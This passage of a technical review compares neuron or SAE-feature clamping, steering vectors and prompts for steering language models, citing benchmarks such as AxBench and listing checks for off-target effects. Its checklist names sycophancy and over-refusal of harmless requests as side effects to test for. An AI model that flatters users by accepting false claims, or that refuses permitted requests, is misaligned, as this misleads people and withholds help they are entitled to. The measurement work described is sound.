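Screening improved both collateral and stability only in GPT-2-small, the oldest of the four models, and the collateral result was no longer significant after the strictest correction. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean caused 26% less collateral per unit of effect but were hardly more stable. In Gemma, they caused only 4% less collateral and were, if anything, less stable.

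With a Llama SAE four times as large, the predictions still beat the simple baselines, but screening improved stability instead of reducing collateral effects. A tool maker would therefore have to repeat the exercise for every model and SAE. Each group had only 25 to 32 features.

Ong and colleagues tried to predict which way steering would change other behaviours. Similarity between two steering directions was a poor predictor, explaining at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects depend on which behaviour is steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Low similarity to the refusal direction also didn't indicate that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

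They did better by estimating how a push changes on its way through the model:

predicted effect = (Wv) · r

Here v is the steering direction, W is a matrix that estimates the effect of v a few layers later, and r is a vector that detects the other behaviour at that later layer. The researchers learned W and r from unsteered replies. For the largest predicted side effects, the predicted direction of change was right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. These predictions could help a user decide what to test first, but roughly one in four would still get the direction wrong.

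### How much carries over to neurons

The mechanisms should carry over to neurons, because a neuron's write direction enters the same residual stream and can overlap with the same later features. Most neurons also respond to several concepts, which is a reason to expect more side effects from them. But the percentages, Anthropic's range of −5 to 5, and Duan's correlations don't carry over to fifty neurons in Monitor.

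There is direct evidence of a gap between neurons' labels and their effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined GPT-4's descriptions of 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, sampled from those with the highest-scoring descriptions. On average, a neuron was active for only 64% of the test phrases that fitted its description, and only half of the phrases that activated it fitted the description. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

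The researchers then tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. In one kind of test, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", and the researchers replace the chosen neurons' activations with those from the same sentence about 2000. If the neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by description did about as well as randomly chosen ones, while neurons chosen because their activations followed the concept did much better.

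If label searches in an interactive tool worked no better than this, most of what they changed would be off target. There is reason to expect better from Monitor, because its descriptions come from a newer system and zeroing the neurons that matched "bible verses" improved number comparisons, though that is only one task.

Few studies examine what else changes when someone clamps neurons. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports no known earlier work that compared amplification factors by their effect on tasks in a neuron's own language and in others. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* comes closest to testing off-target effects. It compared changing a neuron at every activation with changing it only within the range of activations linked to one concept. Restricting the edit to that range disrupted the model's general abilities significantly less, whether the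 edit zeroed the neuron, weakened it or replaced its value with an average. Monitor's polarity rule is a coarse version of the same idea, with only two ranges, positive and negative.

### Checks for a live tool

The test prompts in the section on measurement include twenty on unrelated subjects. The studies above suggest what to put among them:

| Possible change | What to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
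| Over-refusal | Harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" from XSTest | A refusal |
| Missing caution | A task that needs a safety step | The step disappears |
| False facts | Names, dates and quantities with known answers | A confident new error |
| Shifted opinions | Questions on several political topics, with the options in both orders | More answers on one side |
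| Sycophancy | A false claim, and separately a valid correction | The model accepts the claim or resists the correction |
| Changed manner | Simple everyday requests | Much longer or shorter answers, or a new voice |
| Guessing | Multiple-choice questions with shuffled answers | One letter dominates |

Scores for each row are more useful than one average, because a fall in facts can disappear behind a rise elsewhere.

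Twenty prompts can still miss a real problem. If a side effect appears in a share p of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an off-target effect appears in 5% of replies, twenty prompts give a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, and it takes 59 prompts to raise that chance to 95%. Anyone who plans to rely on a setting should therefore run far more prompts than someone who is only exploring.

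The label also needs checking. The user can collect ten pairs of steered and unsteered answers to neutral questions and show them to somebody who hasn't seen the label. If the label was "ocean" but that person describes the difference as "more formal" or "more worried", the user has learned what the neurons do at that steering strength.

Asking the steered model to restate the question also helps when an answer changes unexpectedly. A wrong restatement suggests that the clamp changed how the model read the prompt. In that case, a tool that can steer only the reply may avoid the error.

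## Clamps compared with steering vectors and prompts

A user who wants sea imagery in a recipe can clamp "ocean" neurons, add an "ocean" vector to the residual stream, or type "Mention the sea in your answer." These methods require very different preparation.

| | Clamp | Steering vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Somebody labels thousands of neurons or features | Somebody collects texts with and without the concept | None |
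| What the user chooses | Search term, units, sign, strength, tokens | Examples, layer, strength, tokens | Wording |
| Access needed | The model's activations | The model's activations | A text box |

Labelling units costs the most, though the maker of the tool usually pays for it. A steering vector is cheap by comparison. *AxBench* used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, at a cost of about $0.008. But labelled units don't require anyone to choose a concept first, so a user can browse them and find something unexpected.

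Prompts, unlike clamps, depend on the model following instructions. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) note in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* that prompts can be fragile because other text can subvert those instructions.

Most of the published comparisons steer with SAE features, so they apply to clamped neurons only indirectly.

### A one-line prompt against Auto Steer

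Goodfire's Auto Steer, part of the API that the company has since withdrawn, automatically turned a request such as "be funny" into a short list of SAE features and values. It generated examples with and without the behaviour, found the features that distinguished them, and calculated a value for each feature.

Sprejer and colleagues compared it with a prompt that included the request. They used 14 requests, of which ten were for harmless styles (such as formal, concise or motivational) and four were relevant to safety, such as being persuasive or misleading. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the 171 MMLU questions described in the section on measurement, for every request and under four conditions, which produced 9,576 answers per model. Besides coherence, the judging model graded behaviour, meaning how well the answer fulfilled the request, out of 5.

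| Model and measure | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Compared with the prompt, Auto Steer raised the behaviour score by less than half a point on each model. It lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the smaller model and 13.5 on the larger one.

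The damage varied greatly between requests. Exam questions already call for formal answers, so "professional" scored 4.9 without steering, and Auto Steer had almost nothing to add. The unsteered answers had no humour, and when Auto Steer added it to the 8B model's answers, accuracy fell to 32% and coherence to 1.4. The request to be educational and accessible reduced the 8B model's accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy stayed near 61% under "concise" and "diplomatic".

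Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the steering mechanism, rather than the requested behaviours, causes most of the damage, because prompts for the same behaviours did no harm. They are probably right, but the prompts were a weak test. They raised the behaviour score by 0.20 on the 8B model and by only 0.02 on the 70B model, and a prompt that barely changes the answers is unlikely to make them less accurate. The study is good evidence that Auto Steer did harm, but much weaker evidence that a prompt could have made the answers equally funny without harm.

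The study also tested only the values that Auto Steer chose. A user with a slider could have lowered them, which might have kept much of the behaviour with less damage. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the default may have suited one model better than the other. The choice of features may also have mattered. In a smaller pilot from January 2025, a language model picked three features from the ten best matches to each request, and on the 70B model its choices beat Auto Steer's on both behaviour and coherence.

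Adding the prompt to Auto Steer recovered about six points of accuracy on each model. It strengthened the behaviour on the 8B model but weakened it on the 70B.

### What a tuned strength can achieve

An attempt to repeat the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration on an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shows how far careful tuning helps. The experimenters steered the model with an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77.

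They first tested steering strengths by hand on Neuronpedia. At a strength of 8, the model's answer to "Who are you?" described it as a large metal structure, and at 11 the answer was repetitive gibberish. When they asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, while the answer at 11 clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower. A strength of 11 therefore worked for one prompt but ruined the answer to the other, as expected from the theory in the section on clamp strength.

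They then ran fifty prompts at each of a range of strengths and had a language model score every answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score, which AxBench introduced, is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

It is 0 if any of the three scores is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer that scores 1 on all three gets 1.

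At low strengths the answers were normal and never mentioned the tower. The tower began to appear at a strength of about half the typical length of the residual stream, which was about 15 at that layer. Fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly at the same point. At higher strengths the tower disappeared again and the model wrote "E E E E E".

Half the stream's length is a dose ratio of 0.5, a third of the average ratio at which random Llama neurons collapsed in Liu's tests. Those tests detected severe repetition, but a judge marks an answer down at much lower doses. The dose ratio also explains why Anthropic's multiples failed here. Five to ten times the feature's maximum would be 24 to 48, a dose ratio of 1.6 to 3.2, and the experimenters found that almost everything above 20 was gibberish.

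At the best strength, on 400 prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model with a system prompt that told it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. The lowest overall score an answer can get above zero is 1, so at least 56% of the steered answers scored zero on at least one of the three measures.

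A lower temperature and a repetition penalty improved fluency without weakening the concept, though neither makes the push any gentler.

Steering more features at once hardly helped. The experimenters found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower and steered two of them, then eight, in layers 11 to 23, using an automatic search to set the strengths. Fluency improved a little and the concept became slightly weaker. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were noisy.

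*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives similar evidence. None of the feature-selection methods it tested on three tasks improved consistently as the number of top-ranked features grew. It attributes this to features with little or negative effect, which eventually outweigh the useful ones. If a single feature isn't working, it therefore makes sense to look for a better one before adding more.

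### The same comparison over hundreds of concepts

The Eiffel Tower is only one concept, and it is unusually easy to mention on request. AxBench covered 500 concepts at each of two layers in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, it tested 14 strengths on ten ordinary instructions, using five to choose the best strength and the other five to score it. The table averages the results from each model's two layers.

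| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and produce the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature, added | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature, clamped | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Prompting did best on both models and was the only method here that improved greatly with the larger one. This makes sense, since a larger model follows instructions better but doesn't necessarily tolerate an added vector better. By the same reasoning as before, at least 83% of the answers with an added SAE feature scored zero on one of the three criteria, even at a tuned strength.

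The prompts were more elaborate than the one-line prompts Sprejer and colleagues used. GPT-4o-mini wrote them under instructions to make the model mention the concept even where it seemed out of place. A fair comparison between a clamp and a prompt needs this sort of effort, because a carelessly written prompt makes the clamp look better than it is.

ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as mean-difference vectors in AxBench, although both act on the residual stream in the same way and AxBench used the same examples for both. The poor result for simple vectors is therefore partly due to how AxBench calculated them, and doesn't show that adding a vector can't work.

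### Features against vectors

AxBench took its SAE features and their labels from Neuronpedia, where a language model had written most of the labels based on the texts that activate each feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that selecting features this way picks the wrong ones. Like the neurons in Liu's ranking, a feature can respond to a concept without making the model write about it.

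One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary". Strengthening it had no useful effect at first, then made the model write "school school school", as if it were continuing from "primary". When a feature for hair in a later layer was set to a suitable strength, the model instead wrote a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

Their test for telling such features apart needs a single run of the model. It first finds the twenty tokens that the feature's direction would favour most if it went straight to the model's output. It then strengthens the feature on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and takes whichever of the twenty tokens now ranks highest. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

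P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

A score near 1 means the feature almost forces one of its own tokens to appear next. Most high-scoring features were in the last third of the network. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features, which suggests that a large share of the candidates in a label search may be poor controls.

The table shows results on AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, using only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

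| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same after filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean-difference vector in AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Prompt in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a twofold to threefold improvement, based on comparing their filtered features with AxBench's published scores. Filtering multiplied the score from their own unfiltered run by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest the rest of the improvement came from different instructions or an unstable judge.

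Filtering also discards the concepts whose features fail the test, while the scores for vectors and prompts still cover every concept. The vectors were not rescored on the remaining concepts alone, as a fair comparison would require, so the figures don't establish that good features beat vectors. The filter is still useful in practice because a user can skip a bad feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute the poor scores of clamped features to their labels. They relabelled the features of Gemma 2 9B with tags, such as "baseball", that people attach to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept up to fifty of the best matches from each site. On several sites, the clamped features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so part of the gain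 probably came from the labels being simpler and easier for any method to express.

They also tried their method without the output score, and it worked nearly as well, which is somewhat at odds with Arad and colleagues' emphasis on the score. Perhaps requiring a clear label and a strong match already excludes most of the features that the score would reject.

Even with these better results, Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in production. Unlike a prompt, steering can test whether a feature causes the model to produce the topic on its label.

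An earlier approach used the SAE to design a vector. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy noticed that a Gemma-2-2B feature active on months, as in "1st of January", made the model write the digits of years. They therefore recorded what steering actually does. For each of 50,000 vectors, they generated steered text and measured how much the average activation of each of 16,384 features changed. They then fitted a linear formula:

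predicted changes = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, M is a fitted matrix, and b is the part of the change that doesn't depend on x. To steer toward feature j, they used

s = Mⱼ/|Mⱼ| − Mb/|Mb|

The first term is the direction that raises feature j fastest. The second subtracts the direction that produces the common side effects in b. They called the method SAE-targeted steering and tested it on nine topics. The overall score is a behaviour score multiplied by a coherence score, each between 0 and 1. Each figure is the overall score at the method's best strength.

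| Topic | Mean-difference vector | SAE feature | SAE-targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Wedding | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Praise | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Christian | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Average of all nine | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The targeted vector was best on seven topics. Chalnev and colleagues used a base model, which hasn't learned to follow instructions, and gave it only the words "I think" to continue for 32 tokens, so the result doesn't show how the method would compare with a prompt. Far above the best strength, the London vector made the model write only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London, a kind of collapse that a test for repeated phrases could easily miss.

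Without any special selection, mean-difference vectors did somewhat better than raw features both here and in AxBench. But features did better on "wedding" and "praise", and a user can try both before choosing.

### Adding against clamping

Comparisons between clamping a feature and adding its direction have given conflicting results. In AxBench, clamping scored lower on average (0.088) than adding the direction (0.165), and a one-sided clamp scored about the same as clamping (0.090). In the Eiffel Tower experiment, by contrast, clamping made the concept more present without harming fluency.

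AxBench covers far more concepts, but its clamping results are odd. Weak settings affected the model in much the same way as very strong ones, making it mention the concept more and follow instructions less. The formula printed in the paper may explain this. An SAE calculates a raw score for each feature and sets the feature's activation to zero if the score is below a threshold. A clamp should subtract the activation, but the printed formula subtracts the raw score. If an inactive feature has a raw score of −30 and the user clamps it to 10, the clamp should add 10d to the stream, where d is the feature's direction, but the printed formula adds 40d. If the code did the same, even a weak setting could have changed the stream a lot. This is a guess from the formula, and checking it would require the code.

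The Eiffel Tower result is also puzzling because a clamp to 8 never pushes harder than an addition of 8. An SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so the clamp pushes equally hard where the feature is inactive and less where it is already active. The experimenters suggested that clamping might counteract other features that suppress the concept, but a weaker push is unlikely to do that. It seems more plausible that clamping avoided overshooting once the model had started to write about the tower. The difference might also not recur, since the experiment covered one concept in one model and the scores were noisy.

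Jørgensen and Hansen obtained good scores with clamping on one of the models used in AxBench, so clamping can't be inherently bad for Gemma. However, they did not test addition. They say AxBench used one strength for all features, but AxBench reports choosing a strength for each concept, so individual tuning is unlikely to explain the gap between the two papers' results.

Neither operation is clearly better on this evidence. If a tool offers both, a user should tune each separately, because the best strength for one may not be the best for the other.

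### Zeroed neurons against added vectors

Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* reports that zeroing a small set of neurons didn't degrade the text or change MMLU scores, whereas it describes steering vectors as brittle at high strengths. Amplifying the neurons did degrade quality.

This is encouraging for Monitor's deactivating function, but the strength scales of the two methods are not equivalent, because an added vector can be scaled up indefinitely while zeroing has a fixed end point. A fair test would compare settings that change the behaviour by the same amount. Stable MMLU scores are also weak evidence on their own, as the section on measurement explains.

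### Choosing a method for a purpose

A prompt is the best starting point for changing the topic or style of ordinary answers. Prompting clearly outperformed steering in AxBench and in the Eiffel Tower experiment, and a prompt takes a minute to try. Prompts can also have off-target effects. In Anthropic's test, a prompt describing the model as opposed to abortion also changed its answers on immigration, so the checks on unrelated questions are worth running on prompted models too.

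Clamping is the right method for finding out what a neuron or feature does. A user who zeroes one and sees the answers change has learned something about how the model works, even if the text becomes somewhat less coherent, as long as clamping random units at the same strength doesn't cause the same change.

A steering vector suits a user who can show examples of a behaviour but can't find a unit for it, or who wants to adjust the behaviour by degrees. Based on AxBench's results, a user who can write code and train the vector would probably do better with a method like ReFT-r1 than with a simple difference of averages.

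These benchmarks provide little evidence about removing a behaviour. AxBench, Chalnev and colleagues, and the Eiffel Tower experiment all tested ways to make a model mention something, as did most of the work on better features. Their results don't settle whether the prompt "Don't mention the sea" works better than zeroing the neurons. Zeroing is a reasonable first choice when the model might ignore the instruction, as long as the user compares it with a prompt on the same questions.

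That comparison is easy to add to the test in the section on measurement. The user runs the thirty prompts again, replacing the clamp with a carefully written instruction in the system prompt, then has someone rate both sets of answers without knowing which is which. If the instruction produces as much of the wanted behaviour with fewer factual errors, the clamp is useful for studying the model but not for writing the answers.
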